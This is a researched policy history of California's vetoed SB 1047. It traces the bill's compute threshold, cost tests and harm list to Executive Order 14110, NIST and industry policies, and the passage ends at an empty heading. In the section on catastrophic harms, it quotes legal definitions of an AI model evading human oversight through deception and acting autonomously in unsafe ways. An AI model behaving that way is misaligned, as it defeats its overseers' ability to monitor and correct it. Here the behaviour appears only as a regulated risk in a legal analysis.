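# Where California's SB 1047 came from: the federal and industry precedents behind the bill

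## SB 1047 and the evidence for what it borrowed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies building the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Fortune (2024) reported that week that the bill would be the first measure in the United States to require safety tests of large models, and that Silicon Valley loudly opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

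The contents of SB 1047 were not entirely new. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three months before Wiener introduced the bill, federal agencies were working on standards, and the leading AI companies had made safety promises to the White House and adopted their own policies. Some of what the bill took from these precedents is documented, but the rest is inferred, sometimes from weak evidence.

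### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to developers of "covered models". In the final version, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of such models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text both houses passed, required developers to protect a model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol was a plan for testing and safeguards that had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

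The bill also required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophes such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and they could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

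Other parts of the bill protected employees who reported violations, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it and worked with its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California, which campaigns on concentrated economic power.

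Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and so might give the public false confidence about smaller models. After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's later bill, SB 53, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

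### Four versions

Legislators amended SB 1047 many times between February and August. Four versions matter for tracing its sources: the version introduced on 7 February, the 20 March version, the June Assembly version, and the final version.

The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had a different title and a rather different mechanism. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability" in the model. If it could, it certified this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it had to put the safeguards in place and follow all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practice and the work of standards bodies.

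Opponents saw this as a trap, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), answered that the developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the finding. The committee expected that most developers could not make the finding before training, but they could still train the model with the safeguards.

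The final version defines none of these four terms. The positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption" and then disappeared, "critical harm" replaced "hazardous capability" as the central term in mid-2024, and a Board of Frontier Models replaced the planned division. A statement such as "SB 1047 made federal guidance binding" can therefore be true of the February version but not the August one, so any claim about borrowing has to specify the version.

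### Training, weights and operations

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, so every version of the bill counted theft or escape of the weights as a safety incident. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. It can add abilities and remove safeguards.

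An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a multiplication. Engineers distinguish floating-point operations (often written FLOP), which use numbers with a fractional part, from integer operations, which use whole numbers. The total number of operations in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. A developer can estimate this total before training, which makes it practical as a legal trigger. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that models' average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train them, although performance on any single task is harder to predict.

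Speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. The bill's definition of a computing cluster required at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

### Orders, promises and statutes

The precedents behind SB 1047 differed from it in legal force. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to make AI developers report on their largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. A later president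 can revoke an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025.

A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because a company that breaks its public promise faces no penalty under the promise itself. A legislature passes a statute, the executive signs it (or the legislature overrides a veto), and it binds people until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

Wiener built his case for the bill on this difference. In February 2024 he told Semafor, a news site, that Biden deserved enormous credit but that "an executive order has its limits". At a hearing on the bill, according to a transcript published by the newsroom CalMatters, he warned that an order "can be revoked in a heartbeat". He thought the 2023 order lacked permanence, so it would have been natural for him to reuse its content in the bill. That motive is a reason to check the bill for borrowed text,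 but it doesn't show that he borrowed any.

### Four grades of evidence

The four kinds of evidence that a bill borrowed from an earlier document are, from strongest to weakest, identical wording, a statement by the bill's author or a legislative committee, matching structure without shared wording, and resemblance alone.

Identical wording is easiest to show with a minor definition. SB 1047 told developers to guard against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, defines the same term in its online glossary. NIST's first definition and California's both begin with an "adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" and continue through the same long sentence about "multiple different attack vectors" and gaining a presence inside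 an organisation's systems. The drafters tidied the grammar and left off NIST's closing clause on the attacker's persistence, but the wording is too close to have been written independently. The bill's source must be this first definition, because the glossary's other definitions have attackers establishing "footholds" where this one and the bill have "presence".

Shorter matches are weaker evidence of borrowing. The 2023 order and the introduced bill both define a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that "helps determine" a model's output, but two engineers might come up with that wording independently. Shared wording can also come from a common source. The introduced bill's definition of an AI model had phrases about "real or virtual environments" and using "model inference to formulate options" that also appear in the 2023 order. The order took them from a 2020 federal statute, as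 the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, so the bill's drafters could have copied either the order or the statute. The committee then worked out a replacement definition of AI, which it said combined elements of NIST's definition and the internationally recognised formulations.

Statements of that kind are the next grade of evidence. The broadest came from Wiener, who said that his bill drew heavily on the 2023 executive order, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. As the bill's author, he knew what his staff had used, but he also had a reason to emphasize the order, since following the White House made the bill look moderate and he needed to get it passed. His remark establishes that the order was a source, but not which clauses came from it.

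The introduced bill resembles the responsible scaling policies of some AI companies in structure, though the phrase "responsible scaling policy" appears nowhere in its text. The bill would have required a developer to judge the danger before training, adopt safeguards unless it could rule the danger out, test the finished model, and hold back release while an unreasonable risk remained. The companies' policies tie further training or release to test results and safeguards in much the same way. Many safety regimes require testing before a product is sold, but far fewer impose requirements before the product exists, so a match on that point is stronger evidence of borrowing than a general likeness would be.

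The only evidence that SB 1047 borrowed its pricing rules from the 2023 order is a shared theme. The introduced bill required developers of covered models and operators of computing clusters to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination among customers. One of the order's policy principles, as published in the Federal Register, concerns dominant firms that use computing power and cloud storage to disadvantage competitors, but its wording and mechanism differ from the bill's. A more direct explanation is the argument made by a co-sponsor, Economic Security California's advocacy arm, which told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and defended the pricing rules on that ground. Resemblance alone should not count as borrowing, here or elsewhere in the bill.

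### What Wiener's office and the committee said

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a continuation of earlier work in its press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The release cited Biden's order and his earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the voluntary commitments of several large California developers, and Newsom's September 2023 executive order, which told state agencies to prepare for generative AI. It described the new duties as basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices". It also quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Defense Department's AI centre, as saying that the bill "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off".

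The release is weaker evidence of how the bill was drafted than it first appears. It gave the threshold of 10^26 operations without giving its source. It also said the bill would help codify the best practices of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, but NIST was launching the consortium that same day, so there were no practices to copy yet. The bill instead referred to NIST guidance that might appear later.

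The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, which staff prepared for a hearing on 2 April 2024, was more specific. The committee wrote that the bill "uses the same threshold" as the reporting requirements in Biden's order. It called the safety duties "generally aligned with" the order's focus, and it found that many companies had already volunteered for guidelines that "track with" the bill's obligations. Anyone can check whether the thresholds are identical by comparing the two texts. "Aligned" and "track with" mean only that the documents are broadly similar, which they could be without any common drafting.

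Wiener went further in the same analysis, describing the duties as "modeled on responsible best practices" that the industry's leading companies had developed first. He did not name a company or a document.

A coalition of industry associations told the committee nearly the opposite. It granted that the bill appeared in some respects to share the goals of the 2023 order, but called it "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in voluntary commitments, federal guidance or foreign law, and singled out the assessment of hazardous capabilities as a novel concept. Each side had something to gain, since a bill looks less reckless when it has precedents. They were also comparing different things. Wiener and the committee were comparing the safeguards, which do overlap. The coalition was looking at the rules' scope and what a developer had to determine to comply, and the companies' promises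 were much less of a model for those.

### The date test

A document that first appeared after SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 cannot have shaped the bill's original design, however closely the two resemble each other. It may still have shaped the amendments. For example, the new round of safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 could have influenced the June or final versions, but not the introduced one. An earlier publication date proves little by itself, since a great deal was in print by early 2024.

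Some of SB 1047's ideas had already appeared in an earlier bill. In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill" of under three pages that could not become law in that form and served to invite comment. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, described a scheme in which the amount of computing power triggered the duties, developers disclosed how they would test for danger and respond to warning signs, cloud companies checked their customers' identities, and the state built CalCompute. All of this was public more than a month before Biden signed the 2023 executive order, so Wiener cannot have first got any of these ideas from the order, even where SB 1047 later borrowed its wording.

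Publication dates are an imperfect guide to what a bill borrowed, because drafters may learn of a proposal from advisers well before it is published. Wiener's office consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, while developing the SB 294 sketch. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the sketch because it would require AI labs to have clear policies for spotting early warning signs and reacting to them.

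The timeline for the computing threshold, though, is unusually clear. TIME reported in September 2023 that SB 294 proposed a threshold without specifying the figure. Wiener told the magazine that he wanted to leave the figure to state lawmakers and that it was "to be discussed and decided." The White House then published a threshold of its own, and five months after the TIME report, Wiener's new bill, SB 1047, included a specific figure.

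## The 10^26-operation threshold from Executive Order 14110

SB 1047 took its computing threshold from Biden's order. The order used the figure more narrowly, to determine which companies had to send reports to the Commerce Department until the department could develop a better test.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from the industry. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to report on an ongoing basis. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

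The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), useful in many contexts, and very good at dangerous tasks such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model still counted if it needed easy modification to perform that well, or if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities.

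A developer had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what it had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. The section did not let Commerce stop anyone from training or releasing a model. SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold.

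The order's definition depended on what a model could do, which a company cannot know before training it. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to set, and regularly update, technical conditions for which models and clusters were covered. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it set those conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

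Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that Paul Scharre, of the think tank the Center for a New American Security, thought experts did not know how to define the dangerous models. That made Commerce's job hard and the placeholder threshold likely to last.

### Why 10^26

The order does not explain the figure. Officials did, briefly, when they presented it. One of them said, by Scharre's account to Henshall, that the threshold would spare current models but would probably catch the next generation of leading ones. CIO Dive, a trade news site, quoted a senior official as saying that it "will not catch any system currently on the market". (The site gave the figure in operations per second, a common slip for what is a total.)

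On this account, the White House set the threshold somewhat above the computation used to train the largest existing models, without finding that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that OpenAI had used a fifth of that amount to train GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Epoch also found that training computation had been doubling every six months for a decade. At that pace, developers would close the fivefold gap in about fourteen months.

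*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used 10^26 operations as an example threshold in July 2023, three months before the executive order. It suggested that a regulator might treat models above that level as potentially dangerous, or exempt all models below it. Such a threshold would be simple and objective, developers could tell in advance whether they would cross it, and those who did could afford to comply. But the paper made no definite recommendation. It could have been the White House's source, though staff could also have arrived at 10^26 independently, since it is the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute.

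The threshold could also have been lower. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered products already on sale.

### The copy in the bill

SB 1047's drafters copied the threshold from the executive order, as its wording and the Senate committee's statement about the shared threshold show. The order, the introduced bill and the final bill all refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". AI researchers usually just write "FLOP", but the order's drafters defined both kinds of operation and mentioned both in the threshold.

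SB 1047 did not include the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data. A company that trained a model on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have had to report to Commerce but would have had no obligations under the California bill, although biological weapons were among the first harms the bill listed. Cost is a plausible reason for the omission. At the prices worked out below, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford, and supporters were presenting SB 1047 as a bill for a handful of very large developers.

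### How the definition changed

In February the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as the law firm Benesch noted, and models of similar performance. The March text defined similar performance using the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used to rate leading models. It covered any model whose developer had used enough computation to expect it to do as well on those benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

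Engineers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so the same performance takes fewer operations each year, which is a known weakness of any fixed threshold. The performance test addressed this by holding the level of ability at a 2024 standard while the number of operations needed to reach it fell. In the operations test, though, the words "in 2024" were left over from earlier drafting, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Wiener had agreed to strike them.

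The committee was also unhappy with the performance test, because the bill did not say who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. Another problem was that as training became more efficient, smaller and smaller firms would have matched 2024's best models and come under the bill.

By June the drafters had replaced the performance test with a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, as the developer reasonably assessed it from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. In its June analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee reassured startups that only a future legislature could change the $100 million figure. As technology improved, the cost test would narrow the bill's reach, which the performance test would have widened.

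The $100 million figure was also already in use, as a description of the threshold, before it became a second condition. *Frontier AI Regulation* had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more, and the bill's campaign site, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that covered models would cost over $100 million to train.

The bill also had to settle who was responsible for a model after someone else fine-tuned it. Under the June text, a fine-tuner became the responsible developer once it had used 3 × 10^25 operations on a covered model. Below that, the original developer stayed responsible. The California Legislature's June analysis questioned whether this was workable, because the original developer would be vouching for models that others had retrained with almost a third of the original computation. Small amounts of retraining matter as well. OpenAI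 said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

The final text also added a $10 million cost test here, and seems to have introduced a mistake. In AGORA's copy, a fine-tuned model below the 3 × 10^25 line counts as a "covered model derivative", and so remains the original developer's responsibility, only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the clause excludes nearly all fine-tuning, which costs less than that. A court might well have read it differently, because so much else in the bill depended on derivatives.

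The last change let a state body revise the operation counts starting in 2027. The Assembly committee wanted this because models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or models at 10^26 might prove harmless and overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. The new figures had to reflect technical developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and be set to target the models that posed the greatest risk.

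In the bill's final version, the Government Operations Agency could revise the computing thresholds by regulation, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted no regulation, the original figures would stay in force. Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 similarly set an interim number and let an agency replace it, but the Commerce Department could have stopped using computation as the test altogether, while California's agency could change only the number of operations.

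### What 10^26 operations cost

A rule of thumb for the language models of the time is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12), trained on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13), therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, after allowing for time spent waiting for data, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $100 million if a chip-hour costs $1.44.

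Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar sum by a different method in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chips would use less precise arithmetic and so run twice as fast, which gave 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, and got $104 million. His estimate predates the cost test, but it shows that the same model could fall below or above $100 million depending on whether failed runs count, which the bill's definition did not settle.

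The table keeps the slower chip and varies only the price.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Test that decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 0.72 × 10^26 | Operations |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | Both at once |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | Cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | Cost |

When chip time costs more than $1.44 an hour, the cost test has no effect, because any model past 10^26 operations has already cost more than $100 million. Below that price, the cost test determines which models the bill covers. At a dollar an hour, a developer could use 40 per cent more than 10^26 operations and remain outside the bill. Faster chips at the same hourly price would also let developers use more operations without being covered, as would the bill's inflation clause, which raised the dollar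 amounts every year from 2026.

This also weakens the agency's power to revise the threshold. Suppose a chip-hour cost a dollar and the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25. The bill would cover no additional models, because a model would still have to cost $100 million to train. Below the crossover price, the agency could raise the effective threshold but could not lower it. The Assembly committee recognized part of this problem, writing that the Legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

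At $1.44 an hour, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $30 million, three times the bill's $10 million minimum. The cost test would have excluded fine-tuned models that met the compute threshold only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour.

### The threshold as a measure of danger

Wiener defended the threshold as a way to decide who had to test. He told the Senate committee that models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be larger than any yet trained, so nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in them without testing. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, he added that the threshold excluded many models that, on the evidence so far, could not cause a critical harm.

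That was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence concerned particular models rather than an amount of computation. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024, so the 2024 tests are weak evidence about it. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned of this problem a year earlier. It suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation but left it to an agency to update the number of operations.

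The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that such thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". It also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because it equated size with risk. Being too narrow was the more serious fault, because a dangerous small model would not have been covered at all, and the cost test made that more likely every year. Being too broad would have made developers of harmless large models pay for testing, which a company spending $100 million on one training run can afford.

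The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the EU also requires more of the companies it covers than Biden's order did, including evaluations of their models. Clark put the cost of reaching 10^25 at about $10 million, including failed runs, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. California's higher threshold kept the number of covered developers small but exempted every model then on the market.

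The threshold was central to the veto. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where it was used.

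His point about small models was sound, and the order's discarded biological threshold would have partly addressed it. The contrast between size and actual risk is weaker, because someone has to decide which models to evaluate before anyone knows how risky they are. SB 1047 used the threshold to select models for evaluation. The setting in which people use a model is a good guide to some risks, such as unfair loan decisions, but a poor guide to whether the model can help someone make a weapon, because the user determines the setting.

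Newsom's stronger objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Neither federal officials nor California legislators had based the 10^26 threshold on such an analysis. Newsom still wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might well be warranted.

### Models above the line, and ways to stay under it

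According to the Associated Press, no publicly available model met California's definition in September 2024, though some companies had probably started building one. The leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so any later count of such models depends on outside estimates. If training computation has kept doubling every six months since GPT-4, the rate Epoch measured, the largest training runs now use well over 10^27 operations.

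*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) still placed 10^26 operations "above the frontier", but it took that ranking from work published in 2024, so it is hard to say whether the coalition's one-year prediction was right. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) called 10^26 a standard trigger for extra scrutiny and said the threshold was meant to rise so that it would keep covering only a few frontier systems.

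*Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested that the threshold should fall. The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. It should rise with the frontier if it exists to pick out the few developers doing something new, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it marks the point at which a model might be able to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's instructions to its agency allowed for both purposes, but the cost test favoured the first.

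Developers can also improve a model's abilities without training it further, by using more computation when it answers, which is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training computation and none attaches a duty to inference. A system that reasons at length, or produces many answers and keeps the best, might need only 10^24 training operations to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. The drafters wrote the order and the bill before this technique became central to the leading models, and neither text provides a way to count inference computation.

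*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one at a fraction of the cost. It reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 30 per cent of 10^26 operations was far above ordinary practice, so it would almost never have shifted responsibility away from the original developer.

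Few critics offer a better trigger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, is among the harshest. She argued in a July 2024 paper, quoted by the Associated Press, that there was "no clear scientific support" for using operation counts as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, conceded in a KSL article that thresholds did not capture exactly what people wanted, but he thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

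*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training computation "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but recommends building on it because regulators can measure it easily. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes using it as a first filter before closer evaluation. LawAI, a legal research institute, took a similar view in its comments on the draft report of the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. It expected any threshold to become obsolete, so it wanted one that officials could update quickly. It still preferred computation, combined with other measures, to rules based on company size.

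SB 1047 partly met that standard. It used computation as a filter to select models for evaluation, and it let an agency update the computation threshold. But it also tied that threshold to a dollar amount that the agency could not change.

### What became of the federal duty

The reporting duty took effect, and the Associated Press reported in September 2024 that companies building models above 10^26 operations already had to report to the Commerce Department. That same month, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 trigger. Commerce had not finalized the rule or replaced the interim threshold when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order, along with many of Biden's other orders, through Executive Order 14148.

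SB 1047 copied the 10^26-operation threshold into its own text without referring to the executive order, so if Newsom had signed the bill, the order's revocation would not have affected California's threshold.

For more than sixteen months, no executive order replaced Executive Order 14110 on this point. Then, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, stresses that the order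 creates no licensing requirement and no duty to seek clearance.

The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a term that sounds like SB 1047's, but the order neither defines it nor sets an operation count. Instead, the order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified set of tests of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities, and to decide how strong a result makes a model "covered". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency has the final say on which models qualify.

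The new framework is closer to what Newsom asked for in that it is based on what a model can do, but it covers only cyber capabilities, and outsiders cannot check it. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the government is not publishing the framework and that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, may see the details. The 2023 order used a public number, so a company, or anyone with a decent estimate of its training run, could work out whether the company had to report.

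The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Participation is voluntary, but according to the same briefing, the administration did require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

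## The list of catastrophic harms

The compute threshold determined which models SB 1047 covered, and a separate list of harms determined which dangers their developers had to test for and which risks could block a release. Much of that list overlaps with the 2023 order's definition of dangerous models, but the bill's drafters copied almost none of the order's wording.

### Three dangers and four harms

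The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by dangerous tasks, which section 3(k) of the Federal Register text describes as posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The section gives three examples. The introduced bill started from harms instead, defining a "hazardous capability" as one that someone could use to enable any of four harms, if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

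| Danger | Example in the 2023 order | Harm in the introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use one | Creation or use of one that results in mass casualties |
| Cyberattack | Enabling powerful attacks on many kinds of target by finding and exploiting flaws automatically | At least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones |
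| Loss of control | Evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | At least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a human |
| Anything else | Open, because the three dangers are only examples | Other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity |

Both texts group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, but this is a standard federal grouping, so the match is weak evidence of copying. The order's example concerns how much easier a model makes it for a non-expert to get a weapon, while the bill's item concerns the casualties, whoever the user is. A model that helped a trained chemist make a deadlier nerve agent could have met the bill's definition without fitting the order's example. No version of the bill specifies how many deaths or injuries count as "mass casualties".

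The bill covered cyberattacks only on critical infrastructure, which it defined as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The order's phrase about serious risks covers much the same interests, probably because both texts draw on the USA PATRIOT Act, a federal security law of 2001. The order's phrase repeats part of that act's definition of critical infrastructure, and the bill's definition follows the same formula.

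The order's third example has only a loose counterpart in the bill. A model that deceives its testers to escape their oversight fits the order's example even if it never harms anyone, but to fit the bill's item it would also have needed the ability to cause $500 million of damage through criminal conduct. A model that runs an enormous fraud unsupervised, on its owner's instructions, fits the bill's item but not the order's example, because it has not escaped its owner's control. The bill's definition of a safety incident was closer to the order's example, since it included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested.

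Wiener said only that the two lists were similar. When Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, criticised the bill for concentrating on hypothetical dangers, he replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill addressed "the same types of risks" as Biden's order. He also cited warnings about CBRN weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic had given in March and July 2023, before Biden signed the order. Companies' scaling policies set capability levels for similar dangers. The drafters could therefore have found the weapons item in several places. They cannot have taken the $500 million figure from section 3(k), which contains no sum of money.

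### Safeguards and later modification

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others may find ways around the training. The order's definition therefore covered dangerous models even if they had safeguards, as well as models that someone could easily make dangerous.

The introduced bill had a similar effect. It counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it, and its definition of modification included removing safeguards. A developer therefore could not call a model harmless because it refused to answer questions about weapons if experts could undo the refusals. Unlike the order, the bill did not require the modification to be easy, so it could cover a capability that experts with a large budget could expose but few criminals could reach.

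Safeguards still mattered at release, because a developer could sell a model with a hazardous capability if no unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms. The order didn't need a similar test, because its definition only triggered a duty to report.

In June, legislators struck the clause about outside experts. The bill's final text asks for a testing procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate". It still requires developers to explain how they assessed the risks of later modification, but it lets them count a model's safeguards in its favour during testing, which the order's definition did not allow.

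### Why a statute needed sharper terms

Loose terms were tolerable in the order because a company that wrongly classed its model as dual-use would only have sent the Commerce Department an unnecessary report, and the interim compute threshold meant that companies did not have to interpret the definition. Under the introduced version of SB 1047, however, a developer that declared its model free of hazardous capabilities had to certify this under penalty of perjury. A first violation could cost up to 10 per cent of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could order the developer to delete the model.

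The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called for "concrete benchmarks and standards" that developers could follow and prosecutors could enforce. The committee worried that so many of the bill's definitions and standards relied on the word "reasonable". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm".

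The list of harms partly answered that complaint by naming three kinds of catastrophe and setting a minimum for two of them. The fourth item, for comparable threats, made the limits uncertain again. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, took "hazardous capabilities" to mean "roughly" the ability to cause $500 million of damage in especially worrisome ways, or a similarly worrying threat. It asked for clarification of the term, on which a perjury charge might depend.

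### From capability to harm

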